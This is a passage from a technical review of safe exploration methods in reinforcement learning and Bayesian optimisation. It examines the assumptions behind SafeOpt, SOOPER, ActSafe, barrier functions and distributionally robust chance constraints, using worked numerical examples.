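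The guarantee on B assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the real one. Users influence this average by choosing the range of the random coefficients, and if the range is too small, all the random functions may be too smooth. PACSBO also uses a neural network to predict the norm. In one test with a very small range, the algorithm stayed safe because the network's prediction was good enough, but the guarantee was almost meaningless. The 2024 paper proves a bound on the norm and leaves the proof of safety to later work.

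The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues contains that proof. Its method discards a few of the largest norms of the random functions and uses the largest remaining norm as B. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, where g may be smoother than overall. With the values used in the paper's experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. Combining the 99% and 89.1% gives a total risk of up to about 12%, compared with 1% for SafeOpt when the user knows the norm.

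The estimate of B was too low for two of 200 test functions. The team had built these functions much like the random ones, so the test checked the calculation more than the assumption behind it. In six simulated control tasks, the algorithm improved the starting policy without a violation, while SafeOpt with a small B repeatedly crashed a simulated lunar lander. The algorithm also safely tuned a real pendulum for 30 trials.

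The theorem assumes that the norm of the unknown function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the true distribution and that the assumption puts them, in effect, in a Bayesian setting. They argue that guessing B also imposes prior beliefs, without letting the data correct them. That is a fair defence, but the method's percentage no longer applies to each drone separately. Their 2026 method does not use the norm. It draws random functions directly and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as error bars. This can handle sudden jumps in g, provided the user's recipe for random functions includes them.

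Wenzel and colleagues measure g on finer and finer grids instead of using the random functions. They calculate the norm of the curve through the data each time and extrapolate to the limit. The theory behind the extrapolation is exact, but it requires g to be somewhat smoother than a function must be to belong to the function space, and applying it to a finite grid is partly a heuristic. One version aims for an upper bound on the norm. The paper reports that it always produced one where the true norm was available, but in its own results for sin(2πx) under the first kernel, the estimate of 4.49873 is slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The shortfall is negligible in practice, but it confirms that the output is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

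This method suits functions that a computer can evaluate, such as a slow control program that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation. It needs noise-free values over the whole domain, and the two-dimensional tests used up to 6,561 points. Collecting such a grid of values on a drone would mean testing the settings that cause crashes.

### Wrong kernels and changing length scales

An agent can allow for an error in its model instead of finding the right one. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) assumes that g lies within a distance Δ of some function in the kernel's space. The method adds Δ√(N/v) to the multiplier β, where N is the number of measurements in a region and v is the model's noise variance. After N measurements of one setting, σ is about √(v/N), so the extra width of the error bars is about Δ however many measurements the agent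 makes.

The theorem bounds regret for an algorithm that may try any setting, so it doesn't guarantee safe exploration. Fiedler and colleagues made the same objection to earlier work on misspecified kernels. Adding the extra width to SafeOpt would also require the user to state Δ, another number with no obvious source.

Refitting the length scale as data arrive poses a different danger, because the first measurements come from a safe region where g may change slowly, so they can suggest a long length scale. That widens the certified region and takes the agent towards places where g may change quickly. In antenna simulations, Castell Blasco and Bouton found that changing the length scale so that the safe region widened increased both exploration and the risk of choosing unsafe points. Stenger and colleagues report that many researchers therefore fix the length scale in advance, usually at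 a short value, though it is not always clear how to choose one for an unknown function.

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) instead calculates a confidence region for the length scale and similar settings, and widens the error bars to cover it. This relies less on one fitted value, but the user still has to choose the family of kernels. A 2019 method steadily shortens the length scale and raises B, so that the model eventually includes the true function. As the 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues points out, the method doesn't guarantee when that will happen, or safety in the meantime. Online conformal methods avoid the norm bound by adjusting their margins in response to results, but they control only the long-run rate of violations.

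### Assumptions that users can check

Data can disprove a value of L or B but never confirm it. If two measurements differ by more than L · d + 2m, then L or m is too small. If the smallest-norm curve through noise-free data has a norm above B, then B is too small. By the time the data reveal the error, the agent has already relied on the wrong value. The data also come only from settings the agent considered safe, where g may be smoothest.

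An engineer can support L with evidence from outside the data by deriving a slope limit from a motor's maximum thrust, comparing it with a simulator, and having a colleague check the calculation. No comparable calculation exists for B, so a user can only assume a value. Repeated readings at a safe setting can test m, although the noise may be larger elsewhere, and repeated flights can test the seed. A manufacturer with thousands of similar drones could partly check the assumption that a new one resembles a random draw, but someone with a single new machine could not.

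A checkable assumption offers no protection until someone checks it, and an L chosen because it lets the agent explore is no better supported than a guessed B. Engineers who can't justify their numbers can still use SafeOpt as a cautious search method where a few failures are acceptable, which is how Fiedler and colleagues interpret its successes so far. But these engineers shouldn't claim the 99% safety guarantee.

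## Learned models of how the system moves

SafeOpt tries one setting per flight, and each flight starts from the same place. An agent that learns a whole policy may choose an action sixty times a second, and each action changes the state in which it makes its next choice. An action that breaks no limit can therefore still be a mistake if it leads to a state where every available action ends in a violation.

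*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) simulates what amounts to a cart that has to stay between positions −20 and 20 on a track. In each step, the position changes by the current speed, and the controller can change the speed by up to 2. Suppose the cart is at position 5 with speed 5. If it keeps that speed, it moves to 10 and can still stop at 19. If it speeds up to 6, it also moves to 10, but even full braking then takes it through 16 and 20 to 22. Speeding up makes it impossible to stay on the track, but the cart doesn't leave the track until the fourth step.

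A state is recoverable if some policy can keep the system within its limits from then on. Position 10 is recoverable at a speed of 5 but not at a speed of 6. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics exactly has to allow for every next state its model permits. Yang and colleagues therefore define a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs in which every state is within the limits and every next state the model permits also has an action in the zone. An agent that starts in the zone always has another action that keeps it there.

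An agent that learns from repeated trials also has to get back to the start. For example, an operator can often reset a batch of chemicals in a reactor only before irreversible reactions begin. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) therefore estimate both the probability that the system is safe at each moment and the probability that a trial ends where a reset is possible. Their method tries a new control only if cautious estimates of both probabilities are high enough. The safety limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk can still add up over a trial.

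### What the model has to get right

Learned dynamics are a model of f, the function that gives the next state apart from random noise. With a Gaussian process, each coordinate of the state, such as position or speed, has its own prediction μ and uncertainty σ. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, call the model well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|fⱼ(s, a) − μₙⱼ(s, a)| ≤ βₙ · σₙⱼ(s, a)

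for every coordinate j, state s, action a and episode n. SafeOpt needs the same condition for its safety function. The proof that a Gaussian process meets the condition needs a known bound B on the RKHS norm, now for every coordinate of the dynamics.

Calibration usually means something weaker than a safety proof needs. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 90% of the days for which she gives a 90% chance of rain. By the same standard, 99% error bars for a car are well calibrated if they contain the true next state in 99% of tested transitions, even if they miss it whenever the tyres lose their grip. A safety proof needs them to contain the true next state during skids too.

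### How small errors grow

A model that is accurate for one step can be far off after twenty, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose each one-step prediction is wrong by at most 0.01. Let L be the factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step under the same policy. The total error e then satisfies

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L · eₜ + 0.01

The first term is the old error after one more step of growth, and the second is the new error. If the error starts at zero, it is at most 0.01 × (Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1) after t steps. After 20 steps, this bound is 0.57 if differences grow by 10% a step (L = 1.1) and 0.09 if they shrink by 10% a step (L = 0.9). After 60 steps, or one second for a car that receives 60 commands a second, the bounds are about 30 and just under 0.1. How accurate a model must be to be usable therefore depends on whether the policy steers the system back towards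 its path or lets differences grow.

These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel out. Theorists can also avoid the exponential growth if they need only the average cost of an episode. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation w affects every step. If two predictions of the next state differ by much less than w, the noise makes their outcomes almost indistinguishable, so the error can change the expected later cost only slightly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a bound of this kind. Over an episode of T steps, the expected total cost differs between the model and the real system by at most

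√q · T² · C · e / w

where q is the number of coordinates, C is the highest cost of one step and e is the one-step error in each coordinate. For one coordinate, 20 steps, C = 1 and w = 0.1, an error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.4. An error of 0.01 gives 40, which is uninformative because the total cost can't exceed 20. The bound also gets worse as the noise gets smaller. For a wider class of noise, the exponential growth returns, and the amount of data the agent needs can rise exponentially with the length of the episode.

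### SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues use this kind of argument in SOOPER, a method that switches to a cautious fallback policy when predicted costs approach the budget. The fallback can come from a simulator or recorded data. It has to be safe, but it can be slow or otherwise perform badly.

After each episode, the agent updates its set of plausible models, which contains every function that has stayed within the error bars in all episodes so far. Ideally, the agent would find the model in this set under which the fallback costs most. That search is intractable, so SOOPER uses the mean prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty:

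Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ]

This is the pessimistic cost of taking action a in state s and following the fallback from then on. The theorem sets the charge at

λ = C′ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √q) · β/w

where C′ is the larger of C and a bound on the kernel. For a car with seven coordinates, γ = 0.99, C′ = 1, β = 5 and w = 0.1, λ is about 18,000. A constant uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 1,800 to the predicted cost, although the true discounted cost can't exceed 100. At that level of uncertainty, an agent that followed the formula would hardly ever explore.

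Before each action, the agent adds up what it has spent and what a retreat would cost. It takes the action proposed by the learned policy only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d

where d is the budget. Suppose d is 1 and discounting is negligible. If the agent has spent 0.3 and the pessimistic cost is 0.5, it goes ahead. If it has spent 0.6 and the pessimistic cost is 0.45, it switches to the fallback.

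The learned policy trains in simulated episodes that end wherever the real agent would switch to the fallback. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there, so the policy learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can safely earn more by continuing. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which makes it explore.

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes the following:

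- The noise is Gaussian, averages zero, and has the same spread at every step, independently of earlier steps.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs have known Lipschitz constants.
- Each coordinate of the dynamics belongs to the kernel's function space and has a norm of at most a known B.
- The model is well-calibrated in every episode.
- The fallback meets the budget from the start of an episode under every model that is plausible before exploration begins.
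- The agent knows the reward and cost functions, or learns them under a further assumption like the one about the dynamics.
- The system returns to a fresh starting state after each episode.

δ covers only the risk that the error bars are wrong. Even if they are right, the theorem limits an average, so a single episode can far exceed the budget.

The proof also has a gap that matters when chance plays a large part. It bounds the cost after a switch by the fallback's average cost over all possible next states, but the agent switches only in the unlucky states and may keep incurring costs in the lucky ones. Suppose the budget is 1 and a first action with no cost leads with equal probability to a good state or a bad one. The fallback costs nothing from the good state and 1.9 from the bad one. The average is 0.95, so the action passes the test. In the bad state, the agent switches and incurs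 a cost of 1.9. In the good state, it may take an action that costs 0.99, since that also passes. The expected cost is then (0.99 + 1.9)/2, or about 1.45, which exceeds the budget even though the agent knows the dynamics perfectly. The argument works if the fallback's cost fits within the remaining budget from every possible next state, as it does when there is no noise.

Wendl and colleagues also prove that regret over N episodes grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much one can learn about the dynamics from the data. This bound is sublinear in N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), and whether it does depends on the kernel.

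### From simulated robots to a race car

In the experiments, SOOPER replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. It uses the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five runs each. They trained each fallback in a simulator with slightly different physics. The race car's simulator, for instance, ignored the interaction between tyres and ground.

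SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it performed at least as well as every other method that did so. The team estimated costs by averaging over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the budget. In another test, the team shifted each action by a random amount of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, which breaks the assumption of Gaussian noise. Costs still stayed within budget, even though the fallbacks had trained without this disturbance.

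The fallback also helped the agent learn. When the team halved the goal's radius in a navigation task from 0.3 to 0.15, agents that started their learned policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. SOOPER succeeded by starting from the fallback, which had trained on the larger goal. An agent that started from the same policy and used emergency braking as its fallback stayed within budget but learned more slowly.

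The team then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a target behind three tyres, sending it 60 commands a second. Over five runs, the car ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward, and its average cost stayed within budget throughout. The fallback in these runs came from a simulator. A second experiment used a fallback derived from 25,000 recorded transitions, or roughly ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved while staying within budget.

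### Checking the whole policy in advance

Some methods predict the cost of an entire policy before the episode starts, which avoids the gap in SOOPER's proof. ActSafe, the method of As and colleagues, keeps a list of safe policies, much as SafeOpt keeps a list of safe settings. A new policy π joins if some policy π′ already on the list satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

Here P(π′) is the expected cost of π′ under the worst plausible model, and D bounds how much higher the expected cost of π could be. D grows with the difference between the two policies' actions.

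These steps can be tiny. In episodes of 100 steps, with a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1, and Lipschitz constants of 1 for both the dynamics and the costs, a budget margin of 1 lets the two policies' actions differ by only about 0.00001 on average. ActSafe first spends a fixed number of episodes on the safe policies expected to give the most information, then pursues reward. Its guarantee covers expected cost during both stages, but Wendl and colleagues object that performance can be arbitrarily poor during the first stage.

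*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the worst plausible model with a finite sample. The agent draws M functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts and trims them to fit the error bars as data arrive. A policy has to meet the budget under all M of them, with a margin to spare. If one of the functions is close enough to the real dynamics, the policy meets the budget in reality too. The theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, because either the error bars or the sample can fail. To limit the second risk to δ, the agent needs

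M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−q(B²/2 + φ)))

where φ is a positive number that rises as the required closeness gets stricter. Even with φ set to zero, a system with four coordinates, B = 2 and δ = 0.01 needs about 13,700 functions. With B = 5, it needs more than 10²².

The method also requires the agent to collect a minimum amount of information in each episode, whereas SOOPER uses an uncertainty bonus that needs tuning. The requirement has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it.

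In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the method stayed within budget in every episode. A version that checked only the mean prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks, so the agent's uncertainty was useful for predicting danger.

### Barriers and feasible zones

A barrier function limits the chance of ever entering an unsafe state, rather than the average cost. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) describes it as a function that is low in the initial states, high in the unsafe ones, and decreasing on average with each step. If it is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with one cent, never borrows and plays only fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever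 reaching a dollar.

The agent has to learn from data whether the barrier decreases. If errors in the learned dynamics hide an average increase of 0.001 per step, the bound rises by the same amount each step and exceeds 100% within 1,000 steps. Majumdar and colleagues learn the barrier and the policy together and replace actions that the barrier marks as unsafe. Their guarantee is weakest at the beginning and improves as the agent explores.

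The method of Yang and colleagues applies to systems without noise, with limits that must hold at every step. The agent finds the largest feasible zone under its current model, collects data throughout the zone, and uses a Lipschitz constant L to rule out some possible next states outside it. A more precise model allows a larger zone, which supplies more data. The process stops at what the paper calls an equilibrium, where neither the zone nor the model can improve.

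This equilibrium can fall far short of the truly safe region. For the cart, the real L is 1.73, and small overestimates had very different effects:

| Value of L used | Share of the truly safe zone that the agent found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value of L and lowering it until the results are reasonable, but never below the true value. But an engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop.

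They also argue that an agent can stay safe with a wrong model if the model errs on the pessimistic side. For example, a car is still safe if its model predicts that it needs 10 to 12 metres to stop and it really needs 9. Their formal condition is that, for every state and action, the worst next state in the model is at least as dangerous as the real one. (Their prose states this backwards, but the formula is clear.) The argument is sound, and it shows that safety doesn't require full calibration.

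However, the condition is hard to check because it refers to the real next state for every action, including those the agent has never tried. Whether a model is pessimistic also depends on where the danger is. For example, a model that exaggerates how far a car drifts left is pessimistic when there is a wall on the left but optimistic when the wall is on the right.

### When neural networks supply the error bars

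The theorems for SOOPER, ActSafe and the sampling method use Gaussian processes with known constants, but the methods' largest experiments use neural networks because Gaussian processes need too much computing time for large data sets. In the sampling paper's race car experiment, the model also had 45 inputs, because the team had to include past measurements to account for delays. The comparison below shows how much that paper's experiments depart from the assumptions of its theorem.

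| | Theorem | Main Gaussian process experiments | Neural network experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | From the formula for M | 30 | 5 |
| Source of the models | Whole functions from the prior | A new random draw at each step | Separately trained networks |
| Safety constraint | Exact | Penalty for exceeding the budget | Approximate, with learned cost estimates |

The team describes the neural version as an empirical heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". Nothing guarantees that any of the five networks is close to the real dynamics. Neural networks also have no B from which to calculate β, so users can't calculate λ, the penalty for uncertainty, from SOOPER's formula and have to choose it by experiment. When Wendl and colleagues varied λ on the cart-and-pole task, higher values kept costs within budget more reliably but earned less reward.

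Five models are few, even in the ideal case where the real dynamics are statistically indistinguishable from the five networks. For a policy chosen without looking at the networks, the chance that the real cost exceeds all five predictions would be one in six. With 30 networks, it would be one in 31. But the agent searches for policies that look safe under all five, which makes it more likely to find one whose danger they all miss. A safety margin can compensate, but the theory does not give its size for a neural network. The networks may also share a mistake, since they have the same design and learn from the same data. For example, if all five extend a straight line where the real function bends, their close agreement will wrongly suggest that the prediction is certain.

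Evidence on calibration away from the data is mostly indirect. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that networks trained from scratch typically start out poorly calibrated. The team therefore first trained them on existing data, which for the race car meant 25,000 transitions from a safe but mediocre policy. Wendl and colleagues found that ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. Both teams support their models mainly with the rewards and costs of whole runs, not with counts of how often the real next state fell outside the error bars. Such runs test the model only where the agent went, not in places it avoided or would reach with a bolder policy.

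The experimental results are still encouraging. In the sampling paper's simulations, the neural version stayed within budget in all 25 runs on each task. The comparison version, which used only the average of the networks' predictions, did not always stay within budget. On the real car, over three runs of 75 episodes, the full method stayed within budget and the comparison version incurred higher costs. As and colleagues claim that ActSafe significantly reduces violations in large simulated tasks, but not that it eliminates them.

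If each whole learning run counts as one trial, 25 independent runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 11% of runs. The upper limit is 45% for five runs and 63% for three. But the 25 runs were not fully independent, because they shared five starting models that had all learned from the same data set.

The theorem for the sampling method is still useful because it shows what the networks must get right. If at least one network is close enough to the real dynamics, and the safety margin is large enough, a policy that meets the budget under all of the networks also meets it in reality. This holds for neural networks as well as for Gaussian processes, given the same Gaussian noise. But the neural version provides no calculated probability that the condition is true, so its users have no δ to report.

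SOOPER's users can at least test its pessimistic cost estimate directly, by recording the cost that follows each time the agent switches and comparing the average with the estimate. If the average is higher, the model is not pessimistic enough. If it is lower, that supports the estimate in the states where the agent switched, but not in the states where it should have switched and didn't.

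## Safety under a whole set of possible distributions

The theorem for SOOPER assumes Gaussian noise with a known spread. In practice, engineers have only an estimate of how gusts, sensor errors or tyre slip are distributed. A policy that keeps the risk just below ε under the estimate can exceed it if the real distribution is slightly different. Distributionally robust methods therefore replace the single distribution with an ambiguity set, usually a ball of radius ρ around the estimate, and require

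P(violation) ≤ ε for every distribution P in the set

A distributionally robust chance constraint requires a policy's probability of failure to be at most ε under every distribution in a set. To check it, a planner looks for the distribution under which the policy is most likely to fail and compares that worst-case probability with ε. The planner does not have to identify the true distribution, as long as the set contains it.

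### Which distributions to include

Older methods use the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Suppose a drone's smallest distance to a wall varies between flights with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the chance of a result k or more standard deviations below the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). To keep the crash risk to at most 5%, the average distance therefore has to be 44 cm, compared with 16 cm if the distribution is known to be normal. Such sets never shrink to a single distribution, as Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) point out in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, so the drone would still need an average distance of 44 cm after a million flights.

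A total variation ball of radius ρ contains every distribution that differs from the estimate by at most ρ in the probability of any event. With a radius of 0.02, guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 5% across the ball requires a violation probability of at most 3% under the estimate. No policy can be guaranteed to stay within 1% at this radius, even if its violation probability under the estimate is zero, because the ball includes distributions that shift 2% of the probability to violations.

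Other divergences compare the two distributions outcome by outcome. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann cite a result by Hu and Hong (2013) that the robust constraint for this divergence is equivalent to an ordinary constraint with a smaller ε. At a radius of 0.02, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 5% for every distribution in the ball requires a failure probability of at most about 1.8% under the estimate. But any outcome with zero probability under the estimate also has zero probability under every distribution in the ball. If the estimate consists of 100 recorded gusts, none strong enough to cause a crash, every distribution in the ball gives a crash probability of zero.

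The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far probability has to move. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another, which depends on how much sand moves and how far. In the standard version, making every gust 0.04 m/s stronger gives a distance of 0.04. Making one gust in a thousand 40 m/s stronger gives the same distance, so a ball of that radius includes both changed distributions. The user has to choose the units of distance, for instance by deciding how many degrees of temperature are equivalent to one metre per second of wind.

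| Ambiguity set | Errors it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Given mean and covariance | Any error in the distribution's shape | Stays large however much data there is |
| Total variation ball | A fraction ρ of cases behaving in any way at all | Cannot support a promise below ρ |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | Wrong frequencies for outcomes that the estimate allows | Leaves out outcomes that the estimate rules out |
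| Wasserstein ball | Small shifts in many outcomes or large shifts in a few | Depends on the choice of distance and needs a lot of data |

### The five smallest distances

For a Wasserstein ball around N recorded samples, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann turn the robust constraint into a simple sum. Let dᵢ be the distance from a sample to the nearest unsafe value, sorted from smallest to largest. For any radius above zero, a decision satisfies the constraint exactly when

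(1/N) · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_εN) ≥ ρ

Each sample has probability 1/N. Moving the samples nearest the unsafe region into it raises the violation probability with the least movement, so the left-hand side is the smallest probability-weighted distance that makes a fraction ε of the samples unsafe. If that distance is at least ρ, no distribution in the ball has a violation probability above ε.

With 100 samples and ε = 0.05, the five smallest distances must therefore add up to at least 100ρ. Suppose a drone has recorded 100 gusts, and the five most dangerous would have caused a crash if they had been 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 m/s stronger. These distances add up to 4.0, so the constraint holds for any radius up to 0.04 m/s. At a radius of 0.03, the gusts can be shifted by a total of 3.0. In the worst case, 2.6 of this moves the first four gusts into the unsafe region, and the remaining 0.4 is enough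 to move 29% of the fifth gust's probability, so the risk is about 4.3%. A gust that did cause a crash has a distance of zero. The constraint can still hold with a few of these, but the distances of the other gusts among the five must then add up to at least 100ρ.

The distances depend on the drone's route, so a planner that also searches for the best route has to optimise over them. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann give an exact formulation for common types of linear constraint, but it needs one yes-or-no variable per sample, which makes it slow to solve for large data sets. One popular shortcut limits conditional value at risk, and another divides ε among the constraints using Boole's inequality. They prove that both can lead to much worse plans than the exact method, and that neither shortcut is always better than the other.

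### Where the radius comes from

For independent samples, finite-sample theorems give a radius at which the ball contains the real distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. When each sample consists of d numbers and d is more than 2, this radius shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes about 2ᵈ times as much data. For a disturbance described by three forces and three torques, d is 6, and a planner with 100 samples would need about 6,400 to halve the radius.

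The problem gets much worse if each sample is a whole flight, because fifty steps with six numbers each make 300 dimensions, and halving the radius would take about 10⁹⁰ times as much data. Planners avoid this by making another independence assumption, that the disturbance at each step is a separate draw from the same six-dimensional distribution.

A planner can also calculate the radius from the data at hand, as in *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026). The method draws a box around one batch of samples, divides it into cells, and counts how many samples from a second batch fall in each cell. It uses these counts to calculate a confidence interval for each cell's probability. The radius is the largest transport distance from the estimate to any distribution that fits the intervals. Because a sample could lie anywhere in its cell, the radius can't be smaller than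 about half a cell's diagonal. Narrower cells lower this limit, but in six dimensions halving their width takes 64 times as many cells.

All these results require independent samples from the distribution that the guarantee describes. Figueiredo and colleagues assume two fixed data sets, collected in advance. An exploring agent rarely has such data. A hundred readings from one gusty minute may contain little more information than one reading. The agent also uses the results of earlier flights to choose the next one. If it avoids a narrow passage after a near miss, it stops collecting data on the turbulence there. A new policy may then take the drone somewhere with different turbulence, a change called feedback shift. If the wind is the same wherever the drone flies, the agent's choices don't cause these problems, but readings taken close together are still not independent.

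### A radius set by hand

A safety filter lets a fast controller act freely and overrides it only when necessary. The filter in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates at each moment how long the fast controller can continue before a backup policy has to take over. For each candidate switching time, it typically simulates 1,000 runs with disturbances drawn from the estimated distribution and calculates an upper confidence limit on the failure probability. It then selects the latest switching time for which this limit is low enough.

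To account for the radius ρ, the filter also counts near-failures in simulation as failures. Let L be the fastest rate at which the safety margin can change as the disturbances change. If every real disturbance sequence lies within ρ of a simulated one, each real failure corresponds to a simulated run with a margin of at most L · ρ, so the filter counts all such runs as failures. For a simulated racing car, the team used L = 2 and ρ = 0.25, so a run counted as a failure if the car came within half a metre of the edge of the track.

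The theorem assumes that the real distribution lies in a ball of known radius. According to the paper, an unknown radius "can be treated as a tuning parameter", which is common in this field. But tuning provides no evidence that the assumption is true. The theorem's δ covers only the randomness of the simulated runs, so the chance that the radius is too small is an additional risk.

This filter also uses a strict version of the Wasserstein distance, in which no part of the probability may move further than ρ. If even one gust in a million is stronger than that allows, the real distribution is outside the ball. A normal distribution is always outside the ball, because by this measure it is infinitely far from any finite set of samples.

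In the main simulations, a vehicle had to steer around two obstacles. The team constructed the estimate by shifting real disturbances by ρ, which made the assumption true. With ε = 0.1, the vehicle stayed safe in 24 of 25 runs, compared with four for an earlier version of the filter that ignored random disturbances. With ε = 0.05, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the number of safe runs only from 23 to 24, while the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds. A user choosing a radius from these runs would have had little evidence about its effect on safety, but the shorter travel time would have been a clear reason to prefer a small one.

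Each certificate also covers only one decision of the filter. The filter keeps postponing the switch as long as the risk from that moment on seems acceptable, so the risks add up over the run. With ε = 0.5, only three of 25 runs stayed safe, although each certified plan had a failure probability of at most 50%. Cherenson and colleagues note that lowering ε and δ over time could extend the guarantee to a whole run, but would make the filter more cautious.

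In a harder test, the racing car faced disturbances based on the errors that a simple car model made on recorded laps. The filter raised the share of half laps completed safely from 76% to 92% and lowered the average speed by less than 2%. The backup policy was a slow controller that the team had designed by hand but not formally verified, so these results are evidence that the filter is useful but do not prove safety.

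### Two environments that no learner can tell apart

Even with the right radius, an agent may be unable to learn what it needs. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that explores a training environment and then has to perform well in every environment close to it. An environment is close if, for each state and action, its distribution of the next state lies in a total variation ball around the training environment's distribution. Distributions in the ball may give positive probability to next states that never occur in training.

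The example has two states, good and bad. An episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. Each step earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The better action is action 0 in the first environment and action 1 in the second, and the two environments are otherwise identical.

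The agent never leaves the good state in training, so it collects the same data in both environments, however it explores. But the ball also contains environments in which the good state leads to the bad one with probability ρ. If ρ is at most q, the agent's expected reward in the worst of these is

1 + (1 − ρ)(2 − ρ) + ρ(x − ρ)

where x is p if the agent would take the better action in the bad state and q if it would take the other. The wrong action costs ρ(p − q) per episode. Since the data don't favour either action, every agent has an expected loss of at least half that amount in one of the two environments. With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the loss is 0.04 per episode and 40 over a thousand episodes. By extending the example to longer episodes, Lu and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of order ρHK for K episodes of length H. Regret here compares the worst-case reward of the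 agent's policies with that of the best robust policy.

If the reward counts safe steps, this is a result about safety. In Sridharan and Yoo's dial example, the agent couldn't learn because it had to avoid dangerous settings. Here the agent can take any action in training and still never sees the state that matters. A simulator that can start in any state solves the problem, as does a data set that covers both states. A small chance of reaching the bad state doesn't solve it, because if that chance is 2^(−H) per step, an agent with 30-step episodes visits the bad state only about once in a billion steps.

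Lu and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if some state has a worst-case value of zero, such as a wreck that the agent can't leave and that gives no reward. The worst environment in the ball then sends the agent straight to the wreck, where it has nothing to learn because its actions make no difference. Under this assumption, their algorithm's regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

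The guarantee can be very pessimistic. With ρ = 0.02 at every step, the worst-case chance of ending up in the wreck within 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, however well the agent drives. The guarantee also creates no incentive to learn to recover from a skid that never occurs in training, because the calculation assumes something worse.

### When a price on violations fails

In a robust constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that meet the constraint in the worst case. When only one distribution is possible, the usual method subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, with an adjustable weight λ much like the one Schmid and colleagues give to safety. This works because of strong duality, which means that with the right λ, the best penalized reward equals the best value of the original problem.

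*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that ambiguity can break this equality. In its example, an agent in state A can stay there or try to move to state B, from which it always returns to A. The attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent earns 1 for each step in A, and the constraint requires a minimum discounted number of visits to B. The worst case for the reward is a success probability of 0.75, because the agent then spends the least time in A, whereas the worst case for the constraint is 0.25.

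The paper reports a duality gap of 21/22 for a required total of 1, but no policy in the example can guarantee more than about 0.22. With a required total of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the paper's formulas give 1.727 for the best policy and 1.755 for the pricing method, a small gap of about 0.028.

The agent can achieve the higher value if it can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode. With probability 0.55 it stays in A throughout, and with probability 0.45 it tries to move whenever it is in A. This strategy meets the constraint on average and earns 1.755. Without ambiguity, an agent could get the same result by randomising at every step, but here the two worst cases diverge and the equivalence fails. The gap therefore depends on which policies the designer allows. This is consistent with a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong duality holds for a different class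 of policies. A designer may still reject the coin toss, since the agent never visits B in 55% of episodes.

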